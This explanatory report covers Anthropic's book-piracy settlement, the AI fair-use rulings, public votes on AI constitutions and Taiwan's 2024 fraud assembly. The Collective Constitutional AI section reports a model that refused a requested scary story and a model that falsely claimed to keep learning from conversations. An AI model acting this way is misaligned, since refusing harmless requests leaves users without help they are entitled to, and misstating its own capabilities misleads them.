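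The first payments nevertheless went out in the week of 23 November, at $2,203.56 a work, about 70% of the total. According to AI Law Wiki, Anthropic was paying into the fund in four instalments, and the last $450 million was due in September 2027. Its stock market listing on 19 November 2026 brought that date forward. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) reports that the company now has 30 days to pay. The whole settlement equals less than 2% of that $81.3 billion.

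### Who is paid

If a publishing contract is still in force, the author and publisher each take half by default. An author with one listed book gets about $1,560, while the publisher Bloomsbury, with 14,087 listed titles, stands to receive more than $21 million. Writer Beware reports that many authors resent this because they see themselves as the people the piracy harmed. Some publishers have been more generous. According to Faisal, Wizards of the Coast is giving writers its share for about 400 Dungeons & Dragons books, which comes to about $1.2 million.

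The settlement pays nothing for books without a registered copyright, even if Anthropic downloaded them. Some authors receive nothing because their publisher never filed the registration. The owners of unregistered books can still sue, but US law rarely allows statutory damages without timely registration, so they would have to prove an actual loss or a profit that Anthropic made from the book.

Owners of 1,802 works opted out of the class, and about 100 of these authors and publishers have since filed their own lawsuits. At $150,000 per work, claims for all 1,802 works would total $270 million. The owners who opted out gave up a guaranteed payment for a chance at one up to 50 times larger, and they must cover their own legal costs.

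### Market dilution in *Kadrey v. Meta*

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, another judge on the US District Court for the Northern District of California, decided a similar case. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on books from pirate libraries. Meta won on training, but Chhabria's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) contains an argument that could cost developers far more than piracy claims.

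Chhabria thinks that training on copyrighted books without permission will be illegal in many circumstances because of *market dilution*. A model trained on biographies can produce endless new ones. Even if none of them copies a sentence, together they may take so many buyers that people stop writing biographies. Suppose a publisher needs to sell 5,000 copies of a little-known politician's biography to cover its costs, and normally sells 6,000. If AI-written alternatives take a quarter of the buyers, sales fall to 4,500 and the publisher turns down the next such book. Chhabria expected famous writers to be safe, but Publishers Weekly quotes him as fearing that AI could stop "the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed".

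Alsup had dismissed this kind of harm, reasoning that teaching schoolchildren to write well also produces competing books and that copyright does not protect authors from competition. Chhabria called the analogy "inapt", since one person with a chatbot can produce countless books in very little time. He is right about the scale, but that does not settle whether copyright should respond to it, since copyright would not normally stop anyone from publishing a new biography of the same politician.

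Authors would also have to show that training on their books caused the loss. A model trained only on licensed books and works out of copyright might also write passable romances and would take many of the same readers. The thirteen authors presented no evidence of dilution, so Chhabria had to rule for Meta. He rejected their claim that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training, which is circular because owners lose those fees only if the law already entitles them to charge.

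Anthropic and Meta both used pirate libraries, and both won rulings that training was fair use. Meta faced thirteen authors and no class action, and Judge Chhabria's ruling did not require it to pay anything. Anthropic faced nearly half a million claims and settled them for $1.5 billion.

### Appeals and foreign courts

Alsup's and Chhabria's decisions do not bind other judges, and a settlement sets no precedent. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025), a judge in Delaware rejected the fair use defense of Ross, a start-up that had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's material. In April 2025 the appeal went to the Third Circuit, whose decisions bind judges in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania but not in California, where many AI developers are based. Alsup treated the case as different from Anthropic's because Ross's tool competed directly with the original and did not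 write new text.

In November 2025 a Munich court took a different view of memorisation from Alsup's and ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters. It held that OpenAI's models had stored the lyrics of nine songs and that this was copying, which the EU's exception for text and data mining did not cover. Unlike the authors in Alsup's case, GEMA could show that the chatbot reproduced the lyrics for users. The judgment came from a court of first instance and concerned nine songs, so it settled much less than a general ruling on training would have.

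### What future authors get

The settlement pays for past copying of books on a closed list. It does not cover books written later, and it gives Anthropic no licence for future training. Authors keep their claims over anything Anthropic did after August 2025 and over text its models produce. Several objectors wanted a licensing scheme or credit for sources in Claude's answers, but Martínez-Olguín held that such remedies went beyond the case.

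A novelist who publishes in 2027 can therefore expect a developer to buy one copy, perhaps second-hand. The settlement helps that novelist only by making piracy look expensive, since a $3,000 payment for a book from 2015 does not increase the reward for writing a new one. If Chhabria is right about dilution, the novelist will also face more competition from AI-generated books.

The money also came late. Anthropic downloaded the LibGen files five months after its founding and went public the week before authors received anything. For most of that time, it benefited from the books without their owners knowing it had them.

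### Licence costs as a barrier to entry

If the law required licences, authors would receive money for future training, but small developers might struggle to afford the licences. Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on book licences. A developer with 100 million paying customers could recover that sum with $1 from each, while a start-up with one million would need $100 from each. Vipra and Korinek describe the same fixed-cost problem for chips.

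Chhabria considered it "ridiculous" to suggest that rulings against the companies would stop the technology, since the companies expect to earn billions and can pay. This is persuasive for Meta, which estimated its 2025 revenue from generative AI at $2 billion to $3 billion. The licences would have cost about 3% to 5% of that. The argument is less persuasive for a university laboratory or a small company, which has no such revenue.

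Licences would probably make little difference for the most advanced models, because a developer that can spend $10 billion on a training run can also pay $100 million for them. They would matter more for cheaper models, where Vipra and Korinek expected competition to be strong. A fee set as a share of revenue would spare newcomers, but it would raise nothing directly from open-weight models that developers give away on Hugging Face, so lawmakers might have to charge the cloud companies that run them.

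### Collective licences, levies and opt-outs

With a collective licence, one organisation grants permission for many owners and shares out the fees, as GEMA does for music. Meta found in its negotiations that individual authors usually hold the right to license books for AI training, and that no organisation licensed it for them collectively. The settlement gives an idea of how much administration such a licence would need. The administrator had to contact 594,945 potential claimants, and the court set aside $18.2 million for expenses, about $41 for each claimed work. That is a small share of the settlement's $3,000 per work but more than a licence fee of $20 would cover, at least until a permanent register spread the cost over many years.

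A single licensing body can also set prices like a monopolist, which is why the US Justice Department has supervised the two largest music-licensing organisations under court decrees since 1941. And developers will not pay for a licence if courts decide they may train without one.

A levy avoids that last difficulty because it does not depend on whether training breaks the law. Germany has charged one on recording equipment since 1965 to compensate artists for private copying. A levy of 1% on $100 billion of AI revenue would raise $1 billion a year, and some of it could go to new books. But every way of dividing the money has a flaw. Paying authors by sales would favor the famous ones, whom Chhabria expected to suffer least, while paying the same amount for every title would encourage people to register thousands of AI-written books. Other workers displaced by AI could also fairly ask why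 only authors are compensated. A public wealth fund would avoid both problems by sharing the gains with everyone, though it would not specifically encourage people to write.

An opt-out lets developers train on any work unless its owner objects. The EU adopted this rule for commercial text and data mining in 2019, and the UK government proposed something similar in December 2024. After protests from musicians and writers, Parliament left the proposal out of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 and required ministers to report on the options instead. Opt-outs are cheap for small developers, but they put the work on authors, who can mark their own websites and e-books but not the pirated copies that other people upload. An objection also comes too late for a model that has already been trained on the book. Large publishers can use the threat of opting out to negotiate a fee, but a single novelist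 has almost no bargaining power, because a developer loses very little by leaving out one book.

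## Collective Constitutional AI: public votes on a model's principles

The company that trains a chatbot chooses the principles it follows, and people who dislike them cannot take the company to court, as authors could when Anthropic pirated their books. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways for the public to steer technology, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on them. Anthropic then trained a research model on the resulting principles. The model was about as capable as one trained on the company's own principles and slightly less biased, but only one of the public's principles later helped to train a released model.

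### How a constitution trains a model

A model constitution is a written set of principles that a developer uses to train a model's behaviour. Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, works roughly like this:

1. The chatbot writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. A separate grader model reads a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and picks the answer that fits it better.
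3. Many such choices train a preference model, which can give any answer a score.
4. Further training adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher.

Claude's constitution in 2023 had 58 principles. Anthropic's staff had put it together from sources including the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service.

### Recruiting and voting

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues used a survey company to recruit 1,002 adults who matched the US population by age, gender, income and region. The company's data did not allow matching by race. The researchers admitted only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months, because participants in a pilot without this filter had submitted spam and off-topic remarks. The filter probably made the sample overrepresent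 people interested in AI. The researchers expected little bias because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but hearing of ChatGPT requires much less interest than reading about AI and discussing it.

The participants used Polis, an open-source website where people write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. Each participant had to vote on 30 statements before adding any. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or technically impossible to follow, which left 275.

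Anthropic called this online deliberation, but it was closer to a survey in which the public also writes the questions. Participants did not discuss the 275 statements with each other or put questions to experts, and most saw only a small fraction of the statements.

### How Polis scores agreement

A simple count of votes would let a large group outvote a small one on every statement. Polis is designed to prevent this by grouping like-minded voters and favouring statements that every group supports. It places participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote alike close together, and then divides the map into clusters. It needs no information about party or religion. In this experiment it found two groups.

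Polis then estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree with a statement:

*p = (agree votes in the group + 1) / (all the group's votes on the statement + 2)*

The added 1 and 2 keep a few early votes from affecting the estimate too much. If three people have voted and all agree, *p* is 4/5, or 80%, compared with 301/302, or 99.7%, for 300 people. The statement's score, called group-aware consensus, is the product of these estimates across the groups.

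Suppose 90% of group A and 40% of group B approve of a statement. It scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. A statement that 70% of each group approves of scores 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and ranks higher. If group A contains four-fifths of the participants, 80% of all participants support the first statement and only 70% support the second, so an ordinary vote would rank the first statement higher.

The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number they had counted in Anthropic's constitution. The lowest accepted score was 0.723, so a statement needed at least 72% approval in each group, and about 85% in each if the two approved it equally. The median statement scored 0.70, so the participants agreed on most of them.

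The score also depends on how many groups the software finds. With 85% approval in every group, a statement scores 0.72 if there are two groups but 0.52 if there are four, so a cut-off that is sensible for one exercise can be far too strict for another.

### What the public chose

The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them for training, which produced 75 principles. About half of the ideas also appear in Anthropic's constitution. The public's version put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and access for disabled people, and it more often described good behaviour to encourage than bad behaviour to avoid.

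Abiri (2026) points out in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that an overlap of 50% also means a divergence of 50%. Some of this divergence reflects what the participants thought. They could vote on example statements about respecting non-Western perspectives and not posing as a doctor or lawyer. Both statements resemble principles in Anthropic's constitution, but neither made the final list. Other differences may only mean that nobody raised a subject, such as whether an answer would be suitable for children.

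The groups split over statements that AI should put the common good above individual preferences and that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare, and neither was adopted. The public constitution also has no principle about protecting offensive speech, prioritising marginalised communities or supporting democracy, although the researchers had offered a statement on each. It includes "Choose the response that has the most good qualities", which almost anyone would accept but which gives a model very little guidance. Because Polis rewards agreement, it tends to leave out disputes that somebody has to settle. The model still has to answer questions about free speech, and where the constitution doesn't cover them, its answers depend on the developer's other training.

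### What the training changed

Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and one on its own, keeping everything else the same. Huang and colleagues report these results:

| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6 | 8 |
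| Harmlessness, as rated by people | 0 | 22 |

The ratings use the Elo scale from chess. A lead of 22 points means raters would prefer the model trained on Anthropic's constitution in about 53% of comparisons. The difference is barely statistically significant. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), the Anthropic blog post that first announced the results, reported no significant difference.

To measure bias, the researchers used a test that asks questions without giving enough information to answer them. For example, it might describe a grandfather and a grandson ordering a taxi by phone and ask which of them found the app difficult. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a biased model picks the grandfather. The model trained on the public's constitution was less biased on all nine social dimensions tested (age, disability, gender identity, nationality, physical appearance, race,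 religion, sexual orientation and social class), and it improved most on disability and physical appearance. Anthropic described the overall difference as clear but small. The researchers trained only one model on each constitution, so it is hard to say how much of the difference would reappear if they repeated the training.

The public's constitution did not change the model's political leaning. On questions from opinion surveys, both models' answers were slightly closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives. The publicly guided model's answers were two to three percentage points less like those of every political group, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. This isn't necessarily a failure, even though the participants were a representative sample, since they had asked for impartiality and may not want a chatbot to share their politics.

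Some principles had effects that the participants probably did not expect. One favoured the response that was "least scary", and the model refused to tell a scary story when a user asked for one. Another favoured responses that showed learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the model replied that it was continuously learning and improving. This was misleading because it did not learn from its conversations. The researchers wrote these prompts to bring out differences, so the examples do not show how often such effects occurred.

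Anthropic also reused its existing set of training prompts for both models, and later said this was probably a mistake. A principle about disability has little effect if it is relevant to few of the prompts, so the experiment may have understated the potential effect of the public's constitution. Nobody directly measured how closely either model followed its principles.

### Anthropic's later consultations

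Anthropic later used one clause from the public constitution, about disability, to train a model that it released, according to *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025). In January 2026 the company replaced its list of principles with a much longer document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). It lists Anthropic employees and several Claude models as authors and acknowledges outside reviewers.

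Abiri complains that the new 79-page constitution neither mentions the 2023 experiment nor uses any of its lessons. The complaint about lessons is slightly overstated, because under the constitution, Claude should treat religious, secular and political viewpoints with equal rigour, which is close to what the participants wanted. But readers cannot tell whether the experiment influenced this principle.

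Anthropic has since consulted far more people. In December 2025, nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries told an AI interviewer about their hopes and fears for AI (*What 81,000 people want from AI*). Anthropic (2026) also surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans, of whom 64% feared job losses from AI and 56% feared becoming mentally dependent on it. These exercises collected opinions about AI in general and did not ask anyone to approve or reject a principle.

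Anthropic has also met scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. These groups have no power over the company, and its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* says only that such conversations "might inform" Claude's constitution. But one discussion, about how mentors help people keep to their values, led researchers to give Claude a tool that reminded it of its ethical commitments in the middle of a task. Misaligned behaviour fell markedly in several internal tests, though pausing to use the tool may have helped as much as the reminder.

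### OpenAI's grants and rankings

OpenAI began its own work on public input in May 2023 by offering grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic decision-making. It chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from day to day.

That finding is a problem for any exercise that asks people only once. In the 2023 experiment, a statement with 86% approval in one group and 85% in the other would score 0.731 and become a principle. If approval in the first group dropped to 83% the next day, the score would fall to 0.706 and the statement would be excluded. Developers could repeat the vote regularly, which participants seem to want. A clause calling for regular updates to the rules averaged 85% support in one team's sessions. Developers could also give people more time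 and information to form a considered view before voting. If opinions still change after that, people may have learned something, and the constitution should probably change too.

One of the teams with encouraging results worked with American participants to develop guidelines on how an AI assistant should handle sensitive subjects, including vaccines. Every guideline won more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. But in each session, a small group thought it was wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason, and majority voting produced rules that this group strongly opposed.

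In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible answers to each of a series of prompts and explain their choices. Ranking answers avoids some of the trouble with voting on abstract principles, because someone who votes for "least scary" as a principle can still rank a good ghost story first. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's equivalent of a constitution. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) found that people agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

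The 80% figure probably overstates support for the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already trained on data about human preferences, so it might have agreed with people even where the document was vague. Participants also judged each answer as individuals and did not consider its effects on society. For example, a person may like a persuasive political message they asked for without thinking about the effect of a campaign ordering a million of them.

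OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, the company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. It said it was less likely to change the rules at the top of the Model Spec's hierarchy, which override the others, so the public had the least influence over those rules.

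### Global surveys and public tests

The Collective Intelligence Project has continued its work without depending on a single developer. In 2025 it held six rounds of its Global Dialogues, reaching more than 10,000 people in over 70 countries. The project's *Democracy and AI* lists Meta, the AI company Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes among the organisations that used the findings.

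It also turns public opinion into tests of AI models. About 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives helped to define political bias in a chatbot, with more than 70% agreement across the three groups. Their work produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria for judging the answers. Using a constitution requires the developer's cooperation, but anyone with access to a model can run a test and publish the score, and a government can refuse to buy a model that does badly. The project says that its tests influenced how developers tuned and released models in 2025, but gives no example of a developer changing or delaying a release.

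### How much power each programme hands over

Ovadya and colleagues propose the Democracy Levels, a scale for how much of a decision an organisation has handed to a democratic process. They place Collective Constitutional AI at level 1 and the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions to remove posts, at level 4. The other placements in this table follow from their definitions.

| Level | Effect of the public's decision | Example |
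|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, since the organisation decides alone | A constitution written only by staff |
| 1 | Informs the organisation, which interprets it freely | Collective Constitutional AI, OpenAI's 2025 rankings, Global Dialogues |
| 2 | Takes effect unless the organisation vetoes or amends it by a process fixed in advance | None of these programmes |
| 3 | Binds the organisation, if the decision is feasible and within the agreed subject | None of these programmes |
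| 4 | Binds it, and the process starts automatically in set circumstances | Oversight Board rulings on single posts |
| 5 | Also determines when and how such processes take place | None of these programmes |

OpenAI's grants do not fit the scale well, because the company asked the teams for methods, not decisions. The Oversight Board shows that a body can have power without being representative. It can overrule Meta on a post, but its members are experts who were not chosen to represent the public.

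Anthropic could have moved from level 1 to level 2 without new technology by announcing before the vote how it would merge, reword and reject statements, and promising to use the result unless it failed a published test. A promise without a veto would have reached level 3. Ovadya and colleagues caution against moving up the scale with a poor process, since that commits an organisation to a badly made decision. The 2023 vote would have been a weak basis for a binding promise, because participants had little information and no say in how to resolve conflicts between their principles.

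### Should the company keep the final say?

Abiri argues that publishing a constitution makes a company transparent but does not give it the right to decide. Anthropic places itself above the businesses and users who instruct Claude, and nobody outside the company can amend the text. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, adds that no independent body settles disputes about what an AI constitution means.

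In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026), Carlsmith, who helped write Claude's constitution but speaks here for himself and not for Anthropic, defends publishing such documents. He argues that publication lets people see what a company intends, criticise it and switch to another AI if they disagree. Switching works fairly well for a user who finds a chatbot too preachy, but it does not help someone whose employer or insurer chose the model, or someone harmed with the help of another person's chatbot. Ovadya and colleagues think the case for a democratic process is strongest when a decision affects outsiders who cannot easily opt out.

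Governments could set the principles instead, and Abiri wants public institutions to have that authority. Taiwan's government, which organised a citizen assembly on online fraud in 2024, could turn recommendations into law, which Anthropic's participants could not do. But a government may want fewer limits than a company does. In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded the use of Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Abiri concludes that such limits should not depend on one chief executive's courage. The dispute is also a reason not to leave them entirely to the executive branch. The public constitution would have made no difference, since the limits were in a contract and Anthropic says its constitution does not necessarily cover models for specialised uses.

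### Whose opinions count?

A random sample of 1,000 people can measure American opinion to within about three percentage points. A larger sample still leaves out people whom the recruiters never reach. Some teams funded by OpenAI grants found that participants they recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and OpenAI's 2025 study included only people who could read English. Similarly, the 81,000 interviews with Claude users don't include the views of people who avoid Claude.

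A sample of 1,000 ordinary Americans is still more representative than a few employees in San Francisco. That justifies asking them, but it doesn't justify treating their vote as the will of everyone who uses Claude. Reaching more countries would be difficult. A Filipino team among the grant winners found that speech recognition software struggled with local languages. Organisers of a worldwide vote would also have to decide whether Americans should live with a chatbot whose rules most of them had opposed, or whether each country should have its own rules.

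### How much did the researchers decide?

The 1,002 participants voted, but the researchers chose the examples, removed three-quarters of the statements, set the cut-off and reworded the rest. For instance, they excluded the statement that AI should report illegal activity because a constitution could not give the model that ability. They also merged duplicates, which reduced the weight of ideas that many people had proposed independently, and Anthropic was unsure whether this was right. The organisers made the largest choice before the vote, by asking what rules a chatbot should follow and not whether to build or release one.

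Two or three people split and merged statements separately before comparing results. Huang and colleagues also published their data and code, so anyone can rerun the selection with a different cut-off. They did not do this systematically, so it is unclear how much the final list depends on their choices. Those choices are on the public record, though, whereas a company's internal decisions about which principles to write usually are not.

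### What if the public is wrong?

Polis protects a group from being outvoted, but it cannot correct a mistake that all the groups share. For example, both groups approved of the principle that led the model to describe itself as continuously learning. In the Global Dialogues, 58% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their local elected representatives. If a majority voted to give AI that authority, the result would weaken democracy even though the vote was democratic.

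Company staff make mistakes too, and they have a financial interest in the outcome that the public lacks. The 2023 participants also raised access for disabled people, which Anthropic's own constitution had not specifically addressed. A level 2 process could keep this benefit and still let the company veto decisions that are dangerous or impossible to carry out. The company would have to publish its reasons for each veto and have an outside body check them, because otherwise it could call any unwelcome decision dangerous.

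## Taiwan's 2024 citizen assembly on online fraud

On 23 March 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry consulted 447 people in an online assembly on fraud. On 12 July, the legislature passed an act that makes advertising platforms take action against scams. Ministers had already planned most of the act before the assembly met, though Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, credits the assembly with it.

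Scammers were running fake investment advertisements on social media under the names of famous people, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. An opposition legislator told Tang that, according to police figures, fraud cases had risen about 30% in a year, to roughly 38,000 in 2023 (Taipei Times, 2024). Tang replied that generative AI lets one person impersonate more than 100 people at a time.

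### Who took part

The ministry officially asked the assembly how large platforms should use AI to protect "information integrity", a broader subject than fraud. The term refers roughly to people's ability to trust what they see online and tell where it came from. The ministry commissioned National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University to run the event with Stanford University.

The main record is the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*. The organisers sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers from 111, the government's official sender number, and received 1,760 valid replies, a response rate below 1%. From the respondents, they selected people to match the population by gender, age and region. They also recruited people who work in digital industries, who made up 12 of the 44 discussion groups. *Deliberative Polling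 on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024) adds that 436 of the 447 participants stayed to the end and completed surveys before and after.

Tang later spoke of 450 people in 45 rooms, which is approximately right. The ministry's report mistakenly lists 233 men and 213 women as survey respondents, which adds up to 446. Its percentages fit 223 men, which gives the correct total of 436.

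The sample was much less representative in education and computer use. About 88% of the respondents had a college or graduate degree, and 93% needed a computer or the internet at work. The organisers' target for the second group was roughly 54%, the share among Taiwan's employees. The organisers weighted the results by gender, age and region, which does not correct for education. The assembly heard from few people with little schooling or experience online, who may be easier targets for some scams.

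### How the discussion worked

The organisers used deliberative polling, which surveys the same people before and after they learn about a subject and discuss it. Seven experts had advised on the briefing booklet in February. On the day, the event took one afternoon:

1. Participants watched two videos of about four and a half minutes each.
2. They discussed policy options in groups of about ten on Stanford's online platform.
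3. Each group chose two questions for a panel of eight experts, who answered in a session for everyone.
4. Participants completed the second survey.

Software did much of a human moderator's job. It queued the speakers, limited their time, encouraged quiet members to talk, discouraged abusive language and produced a live transcript. Participants gave it 8.1 out of 10 for equal participation, but 7.0 for covering the important aspects of the topics.

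### What people supported

The ministry counted a score of 6 or more out of 10 as agreement. These are some of the results:

| Proposal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| The government should bear primary responsibility | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| The government should heavily fine platforms whose misuse of AI harms information integrity | 89.9% | 85.5% |
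| The government should suspend offending AI systems until their owners fix them | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 83.1% | 55.6% |

The first two rows show a weakness of the survey. At least 71% of participants must have agreed with both statements, although platforms and government cannot both bear the primary responsibility. The assembly therefore did not really answer its first question, whether to strengthen self-regulation or government supervision.

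The last row is the best evidence that the discussion changed minds, because support for disclosing algorithms fell by 27.5 percentage points in an afternoon. The report does not explain the fall, but participants may have heard that disclosure also helps people evade the filters.

The assembly is best known for the idea of liability for fraudulent advertisements, but no question in the published results concerns it. Tang is the source for that idea, and recalls that one group wanted platforms to label every advertisement "probably scam" unless a verified person had signed it digitally. Another group, Tang says, thought Facebook would "just pay the fine" and wanted the company to repay everything a victim lost through an unsigned advertisement. By Tang's account, a third group pointed out that TikTok had no office in Taiwan and could ignore such a rule, so it suggested slowing the connection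 to TikTok's servers.

These memories are plausible. The ministry's list of the groups' main concerns includes how to enforce penalties against foreign companies and whether fines might be smaller than the profits from breaking the rules. Tang also says that more than 85% of participants approved the whole bundle, but the published survey does not support that. The figure probably comes from the questions about responsibility and fines.

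### From the assembly to the law

- **March 2024.** The day before the assembly, the Taipei Times (2024) reported that the Interior Ministry was already drafting a special anti-fraud law, due to reach the legislature in late April.
- **April.** On the 17th the digital ministry discussed the participants' views with AI companies. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs, they included Meta, Google and Microsoft. The companies responded favourably to the idea of submitting their language models to a government testing centre.
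- **May.** The cabinet approved the fraud bill on the 9th. Chin, in *Cabinet approves bills targeting scams*, reports that foreign platforms would need a legal representative in Taiwan. Those without one, or that ignored an order to remove an advertisement, faced fines of NT$2.5 million to NT$25 million (about US$77,000 to US$770,000). For severe breaches the government could limit a platform's bandwidth or block it. A new premier took office later that month and asked legislators to pass the bill, as Euroview's *Cabinet to focus on fraud* (2024) records.
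- **June and early July.** While the legislature considered the bill, Google and LINE, Taiwan's main messaging service, promised Tang's successor that they would cooperate.
- **July.** The legislature passed the act on the 12th, according to Tseng and Yang, in *The Fraud Prevention Act and the Communications Security and Surveillance Act Amendments*. It came into force on the 31st.
- **September to November.** The ministry named Google, LINE, Meta and TikTok as the platforms it covered. From 30 November they had to act within 24 hours of receiving notice of a fraudulent advertisement, as Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TMT 2025*, explain.

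### What the assembly added

The government had treated fraud as a priority since 2022, when it published its first strategy against it. By May 2023, ten months before the assembly, the financial regulator wanted advertisers to use their real names and platforms to be liable when fraudulent advertisements caused losses, the Taipei Times (2023) reported. By October, under an amended securities law, platforms had 24 hours after a police notice to remove a fake investment advertisement or pay NT$120,000, according to another Taipei Times (2023) report. Tang has described an amendment, apparently the same one, as making Facebook responsible for a victim's losses if the company ignored a warning.

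The Ministry of Digital Affairs was also already planning digital signature checks for online investment advertisements. Its *第11屆第1會期業務報告*, a report to the legislature with figures up to January 2024, lists these checks among the ministry's plans. It also states that the authorities had blocked 38,340 fraudulent web domains since the start of 2023.

The participants' most likely contribution was the power to slow down a platform. The May bill included this power, but reports of the earlier plans do not mention it. The evidence that the idea came from participants is Tang's recollection and the order of events, and officials who were already blocking domains could have thought of it themselves. The assembly may also have encouraged ministers to extend the rules for investment advertisements to all advertisements. The ministry's report claims less than Tang does, and describes the results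 as corresponding to a draft that the cabinet had recently proposed.

A tough law would probably have passed without the assembly, because the opposition was attacking the ministry for doing too little about fraud. Public support can also help a bill through parliament, though, and the governing party had lost its majority in January 2024. The cabinet approved the bill about two weeks after the Interior Ministry had planned to send it to the legislature, so the assembly did not visibly speed it up. On the Democracy Levels scale, the assembly belongs at level 1 with Anthropic's experiment, because the ministry could use the results as it liked.

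### Has fraud fallen?

Tang says that scam advertisements have fallen by more than 90% and that a platform is now jointly liable if it runs one without verifying the advertiser. Tang does not say who measured the fall or how. Fewer scam advertisements would help users, but fraudsters can also move to private messages. Between November 2024 and July 2026, the messaging app LINE took action against 142,006 accounts involved in fraud, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs (2026).

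The ministry also reports that Meta removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, roughly 380,000 a month. Removals rise when a platform gets better at finding scams and when scammers post more of them, so the number is a poor measure of how many people lost money.

Reports of fraud are a more useful measure. In August 2025 the Taipei Times (2025) reported that monthly cases had dropped from an average of 19,000. Two months at that rate would match the police total for all of 2023, so the two figures must count different things and do not form a single trend. The drop is encouraging, but it is hard to say how much the rules for platforms contributed, because the legislature passed new police powers along with the act, and banks and telephone companies also took on new duties.

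The fines were small, as the participants had feared. In May 2025 the Ministry of Digital Affairs fined Meta for two Facebook advertisements that did not disclose who had commissioned and paid for them. The Taipei Times gives the total as NT$1 million, while the ministry's English notice gives NT$50,000 for each case, presumably with a zero missing. A second fine in June brought the total to NT$16 million. Fraud victims in Taiwan lose NT$400 million a day, 70% of it in scams connected to Facebook, according to a magazine report summarised in Digital Watch's *Taiwan targets Facebook scam ads with new penalties*. Both fines together equal less than an hour of those total losses. Liability could be a much stronger deterrent, since compensating one victim for a NT$20 million loss would cost Meta more than both fines.

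Legislators evidently still considered fraud a problem. On 30 December 2025, they increased the penalties for it and allowed prosecutors to have suspicious bank and cryptocurrency accounts flagged, according to Focus Taiwan's *Legislative Yuan passes law amendments to increase fraud penalties* (2025).

### Can AI speed up deliberation?

Taiwan's software chaired the discussion but did not write a common position for the group. The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, does this. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described it in the journal *Science* in October 2024. It works in small groups:

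1. Each person writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system selects those that should do best across the group.
4. People criticise the leading statement in writing. The model revises it, and they vote on the new versions.

More than 5,700 people in Britain took part in the experiments. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. On an evenly split question, that is like four in every hundred people changing sides. The researchers found similar effects in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the British population.

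This early result was promising, but the comparison was fairly weak because the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. The participants also never spoke to each other. The system did not check facts or bring in experts, so a group could agree on a statement that rested on a mistake. In Taiwan, 83% of participants initially supported the disclosure of algorithms. A system built to find common ground in those initial opinions would probably have recommended disclosure, but barely more than half of participants still supported it after an afternoon with other people and experts.

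In a 2025 survey experiment by Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch, 1,850 people in Germany were less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by humans, and expected it to be worse. If people who distrust AI stay away, an assembly about AI will lose the participants it most needs to hear from. Also in 2025, about 8,000 residents of the area around Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis, the website from Anthropic's experiment, to propose ideas for the area's future and vote on them. AI tools from Google sorted thousands of proposals that would have taken staff weeks to read. Unlike a citizen assembly, the project was open to anyone, and the residents did not deliberate together.

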